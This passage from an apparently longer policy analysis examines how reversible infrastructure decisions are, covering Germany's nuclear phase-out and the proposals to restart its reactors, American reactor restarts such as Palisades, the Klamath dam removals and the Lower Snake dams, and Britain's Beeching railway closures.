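The most detailed estimate comes from *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. They had to estimate what Germany's power stations would have done if the reactors had stayed open. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would be misleading, because fuel prices, demand and the amount of wind power also changed.

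The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from individual power stations from 2010 to 2019. The model predicts each station's hourly output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They ran it twice for every hour, once with the reactors Germany actually had and once with the closed reactors still working. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect of the exit.

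The figures below, in gigawatts, are invented to show the calculation for a single winter hour.

| Source | With the closures | If the reactors had stayed open | Effect of the closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Wind and solar | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Coal | 40 | 34 | +6 |
| Gas | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Net imports | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Total demand | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Germany sold more electricity abroad than it bought in those years, so its net imports were negative, and an increase in them mostly meant smaller exports. The wind blows equally hard in both hours and wind farms run whenever they can, so coal stations fill most of the gap.

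In the actual results, too, coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output over the decade. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it the value of lives shortened by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. Wholesale electricity prices also rose.

### Why the estimate came down

The first version of the study, a 2019 working paper, put the cost at about $12 billion a year. That was close to €11 billion at the time, so the currency explains only a small part of the difference. The later version covers more years and allows for the possibility that the exit sped up investment in renewables. If 2 gigawatts of the wind power in the hour above exist only because Germany decided to close its reactors, then keeping them open would have meant 13 gigawatts of wind and solar power instead of 15, and 36 gigawatts of coal power instead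 of 34. The closures then add 4 gigawatts of coal power, a third less than before. This effect probably accounts for part of the revision, but the totals are not enough to work out how much.

The totals also depend heavily on the value placed on a life. In the 2019 version, the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, and these made up more than 70 percent of the cost, at nearly $8 million per death. European governments often use lower values in appraisals, and halving the value would cut the 2019 total by more than a third.

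Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, which also uses hourly generation data, finds that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and 5,800 deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths by March 2026. The closures had by then removed roughly 1,100 TWh of nuclear electricity, so WePlanet's figure implies more than 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about what a coal station emits. That is plausible only if coal replaced almost all the lost electricity, but the hourly data show that gas and reduced exports made up for some of it.

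### Accidents, waste and renewables

Closing the reactors did remove the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk or its cost to conclude that this benefit outweighed the costs of the exit. Reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor working for one year) and have had two very large accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so German reactors that closed by 2019 would have roughly one such accident every thousand years.

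| Assumed cost of one accident | Average cost per year at the historical rate | How often accidents would have to happen to cost €3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| €150 billion | €0.15 billion | Every 50 years |
| €500 billion | €0.5 billion | Every 167 years |
| €6,000 billion | €6 billion | Every 2,000 years |

The damage figure in the first row is close to the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Even at three times that figure, the exit's costs seem to exceed its benefits. Someone who expects damage in the trillions, because central Europe is crowded and the wind could carry fallout over several large cities, can reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. The historical accident rate is a weak guide, since it rests on two events at reactors of other designs. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, as they do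 when they insure a house.

*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) observes that societies tolerate scattered risks more easily than concentrated ones. Road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France but cause less emotion than a plane or train crash. Deschenes makes a similar point about coal, since doctors can seldom trace a death to a particular chimney. This explains why a government might close its reactors before its coal plants, but deaths from air pollution matter no less, and they are the strongest part of the case against Germany's decision to do so.

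The argument from waste is weaker than it appears, because Germany already had decades of used fuel to dispose of and no permanent site for it. Closing the reactors reduced only the amount still to be added. In October 2026 the state of Schleswig-Holstein approved a new interim store for radioactive waste at the site of Krümmel, a reactor that closed permanently in 2011, according to taz's *Radioaktiver Atommüll* (2026).

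Later events give defenders of the exit a better reply. German coal power has fallen by more than half since 2010, while renewable output has more than doubled. If the exit was part of the political bargain that paid for wind and solar power, some of the credit belongs to it. But the same wind farms with the reactors still running would have displaced more coal, and sooner. Whether Germany could have kept the reactors and still built as much wind and solar power is a political question that cannot be answered from the hourly data. The estimate also ends in 2019, so it leaves out the last three reactors, which closed when gas was scarce and renewable output was much larger.

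The climate part of the social cost may be overstated, because the European Union caps the total number of carbon allowances. Extra coal power in Germany used up allowances that others would have bought, so emissions elsewhere should have been lower. Later rules that cancel surplus allowances weaken this effect. The cap does not cover soot and acid gases, and deaths from these make up most of the social cost.

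### What makes a closed reactor hard to revive

Shutting a reactor down is easy to reverse, since operators shut down and restart reactors for every refuelling. A nuclear exit becomes harder to reverse with each later step, and the steps come in a fairly regular order.

The first loss is legal, because German law withdrew each reactor's permission to generate power on its closing date and still forbids new licences for nuclear power stations. A parliamentary majority could change both rules quickly, but the owner would then need a new permit under current safety standards, which would require an environmental assessment and probably face lawsuits.

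The plant then loses staff. Reactor operators must be individually qualified for the type of plant they run and must practise regularly on simulators. Some stay for the dismantling, which needs people who know the building, but their operating skills fade and the older ones retire.

Then workers clean the cooling circuits with chemicals and cut up the equipment. Pumps, turbines and generators are expensive but replaceable. The reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, is much harder to replace because few factories can forge a new one. Decades of operation also leave its inner parts so radioactive that workers have to cut them up under water by remote control. Cooling towers attract the most attention because demolition crews bring them down in seconds, as they did at Philippsburg in 2020, Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and Gundremmingen in 2025. But a tower is a simple structure,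 and a builder could replace it in a few years.

Policy determines how quickly these steps follow one another. Since 2017 German law has required owners to dismantle closed reactors without delay. This makes sense because the experienced staff are still there, the company is still solvent, and the next generation does not inherit the job. American rules give owners up to 60 years, and many closed plants there stand empty. German owners therefore lose the option to restart a reactor, which the American rules happen to preserve.

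The German state paid to keep coal and oil stations available in reserve, but it kept no reactors this way. In November 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, was planning to bring coal and oil stations back from this reserve temporarily, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026).

### The German dispute of 2026

In June 2026 a group of nuclear experts and former plant managers, including former heads of the Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg plants, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Reiche and the leader of the conservative parliamentary group. They called a return to nuclear power "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They asked the government to stop dismantling suitable sites, amend the Atomic Energy Act, simplify permits and create investment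 incentives. On the loss of skills, they pointed out that reactors of German or similar design still operate or are under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina.

Their technical case rests on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. The study concludes that up to 14 reactors could return, some with a higher output than before, if dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. Only nine of the 17 reactors ran past 2011, so the 14 must include at least five that have been shut for 15 years. Restarting those five would require replacing a great deal of equipment, at a cost closer to that of a new plant.

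The study also describes reactivation as so cheap that investors would want it without government support once the political obstacles were gone. But the managers cite the study in a letter that asks for investment incentives. The doubt about cost matters because the price of the electricity depends heavily on the cost of the work and how long the reactor may then run, and neither is known yet. The table assumes a reactor that produces 11 TWh a year and money borrowed at 5 percent. The costs are hypothetical and exclude fuel, staff and maintenance.

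| Cost of bringing back one reactor | Repayment per megawatt-hour over 30 years | Repayment per megawatt-hour over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | €12 | €24 |
| €5 billion | €30 | €59 |
| €10 billion | €59 | €118 |

The last column would matter to a lender, because German governments extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and cut them short in 2011, and a future coalition could change them again. The state could offer to compensate investors for another early closure, but that would be the kind of support described in the study as unnecessary.

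*Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the news site news.de, addresses the claim that reactors could be running again within about four years. It accepts that a lot is technically possible but argues that the costs of a return would outweigh the benefits. Neither side has a price from a contractor who has inspected a half-dismantled German reactor, so both calculations are largely forecasts.

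The owners could settle much of the argument by applying to restart the reactors, but they have not done so. The managers say that operators have no interest under present rules, which separate electricity generation from running the grid, and that nuclear law alone is holding back other investors. The owners may also simply prefer a known expense to an uncertain one, since they already have budgets, permits and contracts for dismantling. Both units at Isar, in Bavaria, are being dismantled. ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026) reports that the operator hopes to find a new use for the site once the reactors are gone, possibly involving nuclear fusion.

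The government is divided in a different way. Reiche's party regrets the exit, and small modular reactors, which factories would build in series, are repeatedly proposed as a cheap alternative. Specialists in her ministry apparently consider them not yet ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). Outside pressure continues. In November the expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear energy, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). The reactors are still being dismantled, which makes a return more expensive every month.

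### Palisades

In the United States, one owner has already taken most of the steps needed to restart a closed reactor. Palisades, a single 805-megawatt reactor on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, began commercial operation in 1971. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022, although its licence ran until 2031, and transferred it to Holtec International, a company that dismantles reactors. Holtec removed the fuel within weeks, but soon afterwards announced that it wanted to restart the plant instead.

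When the plan changed, Holtec had emptied the reactor but had not cut it up, so a restart was still possible. The company first had to regain permission to operate. An American owner who closes a reactor certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the closure is permanent, and there was no established procedure for reversing that certification. Holtec put together a series of exemptions and licence amendments, which the commission approved in 2025. It also had to hire and train operators and repair corroded tubes in the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that use the reactor's heat to make steam.

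Public money made the Palisades restart possible. The federal government lent up to $1.52 billion and Michigan contributed $300 million. The Department of Agriculture also promised more than $1.3 billion to rural electricity cooperatives, largely to help them buy the plant's power. The support began under President Biden and has continued since he left office. Congressman Bill Huizenga, who had voted against the bill that funded the restart, toured the plant with Energy Secretary Chris Wright in October 2026 (Arney 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*).

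Holtec first aimed to restart by the end of 2025, but the schedule has slipped by at least a year. *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company finished the last major projects only in the early summer of 2026. It began loading fuel at the end of August. Then one of the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the uranium, tilted after the loading machine released it. Within two weeks, engineers designed and built a special machine to retrieve it. *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026) reports that Wright, during his visit, hoped for a restart by the end of November. *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026) notes continuing criticism of the plan on safety grounds.

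The Palisades reactor had not restarted by 30 November. All 204 fuel assemblies were in place, workers had bolted the head back on to the reactor vessel, and the plant was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat and pressurise the cooling water, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

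Holtec expects at least 30 more years of service, but the present licence has little more than four left. Repaying the federal loan at 5 percent would add about $68 to the cost of each megawatt-hour over four years, compared with about $16 over 30 years. The economics therefore depend on a licence renewal that the commission has not yet granted. The reactor would be about 85 years old after those 30 years.

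### The other two American restarts

Federal officials have since applied the same approach elsewhere. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, counts three closed plants that are returning under it. The second is Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the unit that partly melted down in 1979. Constellation closed Unit 1 in 2019 because it was losing money, and has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years to match the consumption of its data centres. Constellation estimated that the restart would cost $1.6 billion and later received a federal loan of $1 billion.

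The third, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in 2020 after a windstorm damaged its cooling towers a few months before its planned retirement. Its owner, NextEra, has a 25-year contract with Google and, when the two companies announced the deal, aimed to restart the plant in early 2029. The project includes new cooling towers, which supports the view that a missing tower can be replaced with enough money and time. None of the three American owners had begun to cut up a reactor vessel when they decided to restart, so even three successful restarts would not test the most difficult part of the German managers' proposal.

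## Dams: the Klamath removals and the Lower Snake

American dams, like American reactors, often run on licences that expire. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses non-federal hydroelectric dams for up to 50 years at a time. To get a new licence, an owner must satisfy laws passed since the dam was built. On the Klamath River, which runs from southern Oregon through northern California to the Pacific, the owner of four dams faced that requirement and agreed to give them up. Workers finished removing them in October 2024. Four much larger dams on the lower Snake River in Washington State belong to the federal government, so they never need a new licence. They remain in place after more than two decades of lawsuits.

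### What the Klamath dams produced

The dams belonged to PacifiCorp, a power company that serves six western states. Copco 1 dated from 1918 and Copco 2 from 1925. J.C. Boyle (1958) and Iron Gate (1962) followed as demand for electricity grew. Together they had a capacity of 163 megawatts, about a fifth of the Palisades reactor's, and supplied less than 2 percent of PacifiCorp's electricity.

The removed Klamath dams had few uses besides generating power. According to Daily Energy Insider's *PacifiCorp move to transfer ownership of four hydroelectric dams greenlit*, the builders planned them only for power and made no provision for irrigation, flood control or safe fish passage. Cejnar (2021) points out that they also did not add to the basin's water storage. Farmers get their water through two dams farther upstream, Keno and Link River, which the settlement left standing. PacifiCorp could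 replace the lost electricity through its existing grid.

The dams had cut salmon off from more than 640 kilometres of river and tributaries, and their reservoirs warmed the water and let toxic algae bloom. The Karuk and Yurok tribes, who live along the river, depend on salmon for food, income and ceremonies. In 2002 more than 33,000 adult Chinook salmon died before they could spawn. *Rewilding the upper Klamath River Basin* (Goodman, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest recorded fish kill in the western United States. The dams were only part of the cause, as Inside Climate News' *20,000 Salmon Return to the Klamath* reports that the federal government had given farms priority for water that year, which left the river low. The deaths helped start a tribe-led campaign to remove the dams.

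### Fish ladders or demolition

PacifiCorp began the relicensing process in December 2000, because its licence, first issued in 1954, would expire in 2006. By then the dams had to comply with the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, among other laws, and federal fisheries agencies could require fish passage as a condition of any new licence. According to the trade magazine NS Energy, PacifiCorp proposed to spend about $300 million on fish ladders. The California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency, calculated that removal would be cheaper. PacifiCorp's consultant found flaws in the calculation. The agency corrected some of its data but said that the case for removal had become stronger, and it called relicensing a "once-in-a-generation" chance to restore the river.

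California Trout (2011), a conservation group that campaigned for removal, estimated that customers would pay about $500 million if PacifiCorp kept and upgraded the dams, and at most $200 million if it removed them. In its *Decision Approving a Rate Increase for PacifiCorp* (2011), the California Public Utilities Commission relied less on the size of that gap than on the certainty of removal's capped cost, since relicensing could take eight to 30 years at an unknown cost.

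The $200 million paid for demolition but not for replacement electricity, so comparing it with the $500 million is incomplete. FERC's staff had made a fuller comparison in 2007, estimating that the dams, once they met the agencies' conditions, would cost over $20 million a year more than their electricity was worth. The table compares that loss with the cost of removal, spread over a 50-year licence at 5 percent interest. In both cases customers get the same amount of electricity, which they buy at market prices if the dams are removed.

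| Option | Approximate yearly cost to customers |
|---|---|
| Keep the dams under a new licence | $20 million |
| Remove them, with customers paying $200 million | $11 million |
| Remove them, with customers paying the full $450 million budget | $25 million |

On these rough figures, removal was the better deal for customers only because others paid more than half the cost. A higher electricity price would favour keeping the dams, while the prospect of more lawsuits would favour removing them. The state's contribution let people who wanted salmon back in the river help pay for it, and most of them were not PacifiCorp's customers, so the outside money was not simply a subsidy to those customers.

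### Who paid and who took the risk

In February 2010 PacifiCorp and more than 40 governments, tribes, irrigators and fishing and conservation groups signed a settlement. According to a letter from PacifiCorp, its customers in Oregon and California would pay $200 million, and $250 million in California state bonds would cover only costs above that. Oregon's regulator approved the state's part that September, according to The Columbian's *State approves utility hike to pay for dam removal* (2010).

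California's regulator approved a surcharge of $13.76 million over nine years, or about $1.61 a month for an average household. A trustee would hold and invest the money until demolition began, and customers would benefit from it if the settlement failed. The regulator also confirmed that PacifiCorp could write off the dams by 2020, the planned removal date. Customers would then finish paying for the dams before they came down, and the company would not be left with a stranded asset. The $200 million did not include this cost to customers.

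The regulator's own consumer advocates wanted to wait, because California's voters had not yet approved the bonds and Congress had not yet passed a law the settlement needed. The regulator refused, partly because starting the fund early would give it more time to earn interest. Voters approved the bonds in 2014, but Congress never passed the law. In 2016 the parties rewrote the settlement so that FERC could authorise the removal under its existing powers.

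Liability nearly ended the project. PacifiCorp had agreed to give up the dams on condition that it would not be responsible for anything that went wrong during demolition. A new non-profit, the Klamath River Renewal Corporation, was to take over the licence, but in 2020 FERC insisted that PacifiCorp also remain a licence holder because the non-profit had never removed a dam. Oregon and California saved the deal by becoming licence holders themselves and, with PacifiCorp, promising another $45 million for overruns. FERC's *Order Approving Transfer of License* (2021) accepted this arrangement. Cejnar gives the expected cost at that time as $434 million, close to the $450 million budget.

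FERC's *Final Environmental Impact Statement for Hydropower License Surrender and Decommissioning* (2022), which the Yurok Tribe helped prepare as a cooperating agency, found that removal would do some significant harm and bring many significant benefits. FERC staff recommended removal. The third step of the irreversibility argument rules out this kind of official appraisal. The commissioners voted unanimously for removal in November 2022. Crews took down Copco 2 in 2023, began draining the other reservoirs in January 2024 and finished the demolition that October. The demolition took little more than a year and followed more than two decades of negotiation.

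### What the river gained and lost

Goodman and colleagues counted salmon with sonar about 100 metres below the site of Iron Gate. They estimate that 7,742 Chinook passed the site in 2024 and 13,310 in 2025, or 18 to 19 percent of the Chinook that returned to the Klamath basin each year. No salmon could pass in 2023. Within two seasons, the fish had reached 88 percent of the river length where people had recorded them before the dams.

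That 88 percent measures how far the fish spread, so a few salmon in a distant tributary count as much as a thousand near Iron Gate. Far fewer got past the two remaining dams. Inside Climate News reports that a daytime camera at Keno recorded 2,497 fish in 2025, and that 210 were seen at Link River. The salmon that returned in those two years had hatched before the removal was complete, and some came from a hatchery. Their return is good evidence that fish will use the reopened river, but evidence on whether the population will grow has to come from their offspring, which will mostly return over the next few years.

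In an early sign of breeding, the state wildlife agency, CDFW, counted about 65,000 wild juvenile Chinook in Fall Creek, one of the reopened tributaries. The basin's 2025 run was about 180 percent of the forecast but only 61 percent of the 48-year average, according to National Fisherman. Little of the gain over the forecast can be due to the removal, given when the fish hatched. Drought then lowered the river in 2026, and a parasite killed hundreds of young salmon. The spring run of Chinook, once abundant, has not come back. Some of the monitoring money has also disappeared, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

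The removal work harmed fish and their habitat. Sediment from the reservoirs settled on the gravel below Iron Gate, where many salmon used to spawn, and Goodman and colleagues think this pushed some of them upstream. In early 2024 about 830,000 hatchery fry died after the state released them above Iron Gate and they passed through the tunnel at the dam's base. The law blog Endangered Species Law and Policy complained that supporters of removal ignored the expected loss of thousands of endangered sucker fish that lived in the reservoirs.

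Local residents had objected for years. In a 2010 advisory vote in Siskiyou County, where three of the dams stood, almost 80 percent of voters opposed removal. Homeowners around Copco Lake lost the lake, and some worried about their wells, home values and water for fighting fires. The settlement spread the cost of demolition over hundreds of thousands of electricity customers, but these losses fell on a small community that had never agreed to accept them.

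Rebuilding the dams would be possible but very unlikely. A new owner would need a federal licence, fish passage from the first day, and the land. California has agreed to return about 2,800 acres of that land to the Shasta Indian Nation. The rebuilt dams would generate only a modest amount of electricity, which other sources already supply.

### The Lower Snake

Congress authorised the four Lower Snake dams in 1945, and the Army Corps of Engineers completed them between 1962 and 1975. Inland towns wanted a route to the sea as much as electricity. The dams turned a fast river into a series of deep pools, and barges now carry wheat from Lewiston, Idaho, about 750 kilometres to the Pacific.

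| | Klamath dams | Lower Snake dams |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | PacifiCorp | Federal government |
| Capacity | 163 megawatts | About 3,000 megawatts |
| Other services | Lakes for recreation | Barge route, irrigation, recreation |
| Adult salmon | Could not pass | Can climb fish ladders |
| Licence | Expired in 2006 | None needed |
| Main cost estimate | $450 million to remove the dams and restore the land | $10.3 billion to $27.2 billion to replace their services |

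The Lower Snake estimate comes from a 2022 report for Senator Patty Murray and Governor Jay Inslee of Washington. It found that the region could replace or make up for most of what the dams provide, and Murray and Inslee concluded that this would have to happen before any breaching. Spread over 50 years at 5 percent, the estimated range is $560 million to $1.5 billion a year. The two cost estimates in the table measure different things, so their ratio exaggerates the difference between the rivers, but the Lower Snake would still cost far more because it has a barge route and 18 times as much generating capacity to replace.

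The benefit to fish is also harder to establish. Snake River salmon already get past the dams, but young fish die in the turbines and in the slow, warm pools on their way to the sea. If the four dams were breached, the fish would still have to pass four more on the lower Columbia. A 2020 federal study found that breaching would help Snake River salmon more than the other options it considered, but the agencies chose to keep the dams because breaching would affect power and shipping.

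In December 2023 the Biden administration reached an agreement with Oregon, Washington and four tribes. The federal government promised more than $1 billion over ten years for fish and tribal energy projects in return for a pause in litigation of up to ten years. The agreement paid for studies of how to replace the services of the Lower Snake dams but did not commit anyone to breaching them, which requires the approval of Congress. President Trump cancelled it in June 2025, calling it "radical environmentalism".

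The lawsuits resumed that September, according to Earthjustice, which represents conservation groups in the case. On 25 February 2026 Judge Michael Simon ordered the agencies to spill more water over eight dams so that young salmon avoid the turbines. Schick (2026) reports in *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon* that the order largely restores the measures in the cancelled deal. The agencies had planned to spill less water in 2026 and keep the reservoirs higher, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin. Simon refused other requests, including one for a programme to remove salmon predators, according to The Spokesman-Review.

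RTO Insider's *Judge Orders Spill at Northwest Dams to Aid Salmon, Despite Energy Concerns* (2026) reports that Simon rejected the federal side's argument that spilling water wastes electricity. Barge operators expected more difficulty on the river, according to Capital Press' *Judge grants injunction to change Columbia-Snake dam operations to benefit fish* (2026). Mehaffey (2026) reports that Simon intended to let the case proceed despite the government's motion to dismiss it. The order changes how the agencies run the dams, but nobody has ordered their removal.

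Breaching the Lower Snake dams would be easier to undo than the Klamath removals. The plans the Corps has studied would cut through the earth banks beside each dam and leave the concrete and powerhouse standing. A later government could rebuild the banks, although by then farmers might have moved their wheat to rail and barge companies might have closed.

### How typical the Klamath is

The conservation group American Rivers has counted more than 2,000 dam removals in the United States since 1912. In Europe, the Dam Removal Europe coalition counted 542 barriers removed in 2024. Researchers estimate that European rivers have at least 1.2 million barriers, so this is a tiny share of the total. Most of the removed barriers were low weirs, culverts and old mill dams that no longer served a purpose. The counts are therefore weak evidence about whether large dams that still earn money can be removed.

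Large removals are much rarer. On the Elwha River in Washington State, Congress settled a long dispute over the licensing of two dams by having the federal government buy them, and workers removed them between 2011 and 2014. Goodman and colleagues report that the river's steelhead and rainbow trout, which are one species, have since increased by about 500 percent. On the Penobscot River in Maine, a trust bought dams and removed two of them in 2012 and 2013, while the power company raised output at other nearby dams to make up for the lost electricity. In both cases the buyers paid the owner to give up the dams, as California's bonds helped to do on the Klamath.

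### Why an expiring licence changes the arithmetic

The expired licence, like the worn-out furnace in the incinerator example, removed the Klamath dams' advantage under the replacement rule. PacifiCorp faced at least $300 million of new spending, which turned cheap power stations into loss-making ones. The company also needed approval from agencies that could refuse or delay, so it had a reason to negotiate with people it could previously ignore. If it had built the fish ladders, the next such choice could have been 50 years away.

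Licence renewal reopens the question of whether to keep a dam but doesn't decide it. Seattle's city-owned utility has been renewing its licence for three dams on the Skagit River, which supply about a fifth of the city's electricity. According to Moskowitz (2026), in *Seattle's dams blocked Canadian salmon. That could finally change*, a new agreement requires the utility to plan fish passage around the dams, which could let salmon return to British Columbia. Larger dams earn enough to pay for fish passage, so the same legal pressure can lead to an upgrade instead of removal.

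The Lower Snake dams have no such date. The Corps replaces their ageing turbines a few at a time, and each replacement looks small beside the billions breaching would cost. Lawsuits force the agencies to defend how they run the dams, but do not make anyone compare the cost of breaching with the cost of another 50 years of repairs, fish programmes and litigation. Congress could prompt that comparison by setting a date for the decision, though it would probably have to pay for new rail lines and power supplies first.

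## Railways: Britain's closures after 1963 and America's streetcars

Losses eventually forced the government to reconsider Britain's railways, which, unlike the Klamath dams, had no licence that could expire. Private companies had built the network in the nineteenth century, often with rival lines between the same towns, and the state took it over in 1948. Managers promised that a £1,240 million modernisation plan, launched in 1955, would bring profits by 1962. Instead the railways lost £86 million in 1961, or £118 million including interest, according to *A signal failure?* (Buttle, 2008), a thesis on how the nationalised railways were run.

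That year the government put Richard Beeching, a physicist from the board of the chemical company ICI, in charge of the railways. The National Archives' *The Beeching Axe* describes his mandate as essentially to make them pay their way. He published his plan, *The Reshaping of British Railways*, in March 1963.

### How Beeching counted

Beeching reasoned, much as Insull had about power stations, that track and signals cost nearly the same however few trains used them, so busy routes could cover their costs and quiet ones could not. His staff spent about a year gathering figures on 1961 traffic, work that Buttle calls the first comprehensive analysis of railway costs.

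*The Reshaping of British Railways*, the 1963 Beeching report, compared costs and revenue at three levels. For each route, it compared the revenue from all traffic with the cost of track and signals. For each station, it compared the receipts from traffic that started there with the cost of running the station. For each type of train, it compared the revenue with the cost of moving the train.

More than half of Britain's route mileage did not earn enough to pay for its own track and signals, even without the cost of running trains. More than half of the stations cost more than they took in. A third of the route mileage carried 1 percent of the passengers. Between Thetford and Swaffham in Norfolk, five trains ran each way on weekdays with an average of nine passengers, and fares covered a tenth of the cost.

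Beeching proposed to close 2,363 stations and about 5,000 miles of line, nearly 30 percent of the network. Buses would replace most of the stopping trains. He also wanted to invest in fast trains between cities, coal carried in full trainloads, and a new kind of freight train for containers. The plan involved fewer new closures than the list suggested, since 435 of the stations were already under threat and, by Buttle's count, 234 had closed before the plan came out.

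The Labour Party promised during the 1964 election to halt the closures, but continued them after winning. Between 1950 and 1980, Britain closed 42 percent of its railway, about 13,000 of 31,000 kilometres, and nearly 60 percent of its stations. Closure decisions did not always depend on a line's finances. Some lines in the Scottish Highlands survived because of local lobbying, and the line through central Wales reportedly survived because it crossed so many marginal constituencies.

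### Branch lines and fixed costs

Buttle explains that the method credited each fare to the station that sold the ticket and gave nothing to the station where the passenger got off. A seaside resort's station therefore looked almost unused if its visitors bought their tickets in Birmingham.

Suppose a branch line to such a resort costs £20,000 a year to run. Its own stations sell £10,000 of tickets, so it appears to lose £10,000. Visitors buy another £15,000 of tickets at other stations. Of the combined £25,000, £5,000 pays for travel on the branch and £20,000 for travel on the main line. This invented example assumes that the main-line trains run and cost the same whether or not the branch closes.

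| Passengers who still use the main line after the branch closes | Fares lost | Cost saved | Effect on the railway's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £5,000 | £20,000 | +£15,000 |
| Half | £15,000 | £20,000 | +£5,000 |
| A quarter | £20,000 | £20,000 | 0 |
| None | £25,000 | £20,000 | −£5,000 |

Planners assumed that people would drive or take a bus to the nearest remaining station, but many, once in their cars, drove the whole way. Even a correct assumption would not have justified keeping the emptiest lines open. Closing the line between Thetford and Swaffham would have lost the railway money only if its passengers had been spending nine times as much on other trains as on that line. Lines that stayed open for at least another ten years carried more than 90 percent of the traffic in 1960, so the closed branches cannot have brought much traffic to the main lines.

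Another objection is that some costs remain after a closure. The junction station, the signalling centre and the head office cost about the same with one branch fewer, and the surviving lines have to cover them, as the remaining households do on the heating network. Academic critics complained in 1963 that Beeching's direct and indirect costs did not match economists' variable and fixed costs, which made it hard to tell how much a closure would save.

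Buttle's most telling case is the Stainmore line across the Pennines, which closed in 1962, before Beeching's plan. British Railways ran it wastefully, even sending the crew of the last train home by taxi instead of running a return service that would have met the night train to London. It estimated that closing the line would lose it £2,463 a year in revenue, while an MP who opposed the closure estimated £104,000. The committees that heard passengers' objections had no power to question the railway's figures. They recommended an 18-month delay, which the minister refused. A local firm that sent minerals by the line offered to rent it, but British Railways refused.

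The choice between a full Victorian railway and no railway left out the option of a cheaper railway. Many of the condemned lines had stations staffed all day and signal boxes every few miles. Beeching argued that running fewer trains or closing some stations would still not make a line pay, and he dismissed light railcars as more expensive than buses. He was probably right that these lines would not pay, if paying meant covering every cost. But the Ipswich to Lowestoft line, which he had wanted to close, later survived with few staff and simple signalling, at a much smaller loss.

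### Roads and the wider costs

Critics often complain that Beeching considered only the railway's finances. Policy@Manchester (2013), a University of Manchester blog, notes that nobody asked him to consider road congestion, and argues that the cuts almost certainly made congestion and pollution worse. In *One Big Row*, a thesis on governments and the railways between 1951 and 1964, Loft partly disagrees, arguing that officials did not ignore the social and economic consequences and that the programme grew out of their view of transport as a whole, including the rise of the car.

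The closures can have caused only a small part of the growth in traffic. *Don't blame Beeching for loss-making railways*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, puts car travel in 1963 at 185 billion passenger-kilometres, more than 600 times the travel on the lines Beeching wanted to close. Road traffic was growing by about 10 percent a year, so it added the equivalent of all the passengers on those lines in about a week. The institute favours free markets and would like to pave over disused lines, but the arithmetic does not depend on its politics. The comparison leaves out freight and the onward journeys that former passengers then also made by car, but neither seems likely to change the conclusion.

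### Whether the savings arrived

Beeching expected his whole plan to remove much of the railways' deficit by 1970, but it did not. A common estimate is that the closures saved about £30 million a year, while the railways were still losing over £100 million. The Ministry of Transport later estimated that operating costs had fallen by more than £100 million, but that higher wages had offset much of this. The two figures are compatible because the ministry's covers all the railways' savings, including those on lines that stayed open.

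The savings from railway closures are hard to estimate precisely. According to Buttle, the ministry's statisticians found in 1963 that they could hardly estimate the savings because the parts of the network depended on one another. Earlier closures had saved disappointingly little, and nobody had checked the forecasts afterwards.

The plan's defenders have a reasonable case that things would have been worse without it. TransportXtra's *50 years on from Dr Beeching* argues that most of the rural lines could not cover the cost of running their trains, let alone the track. Closing such a line saves money every year, though not much if it was cheap to run.

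The closures did not make the railway profitable, despite hopes that they would. In 1968 Parliament began to pay grants for unprofitable services that people needed. A government review by David Serpell, a civil servant who had worked with Beeching, concluded in 1982 that a profitable railway would have only 1,630 miles of line, less than a tenth of the network Beeching had taken over. Ministers shelved the review before the next election. Judging lines by their profitability gives no obvious point at which to stop closing them, and politicians eventually chose one.

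In 1963 the railway subsidised 52 replacement bus services, at an average of less than £1,800 each for the year. Most of the replacement buses disappeared within two years for lack of passengers, leaving people without cars with no substitute for the trains.

### What the closures did to places

The best evidence on the long-run effects comes from Gibbons, Heblich and Pinchbeck (2018), *The Spatial Impacts of a Massive Rail Disinvestment Program*. They had to separate the effect of losing a railway from the decline that had made it unprofitable, because places that lost their trains had often been growing slowly for decades.

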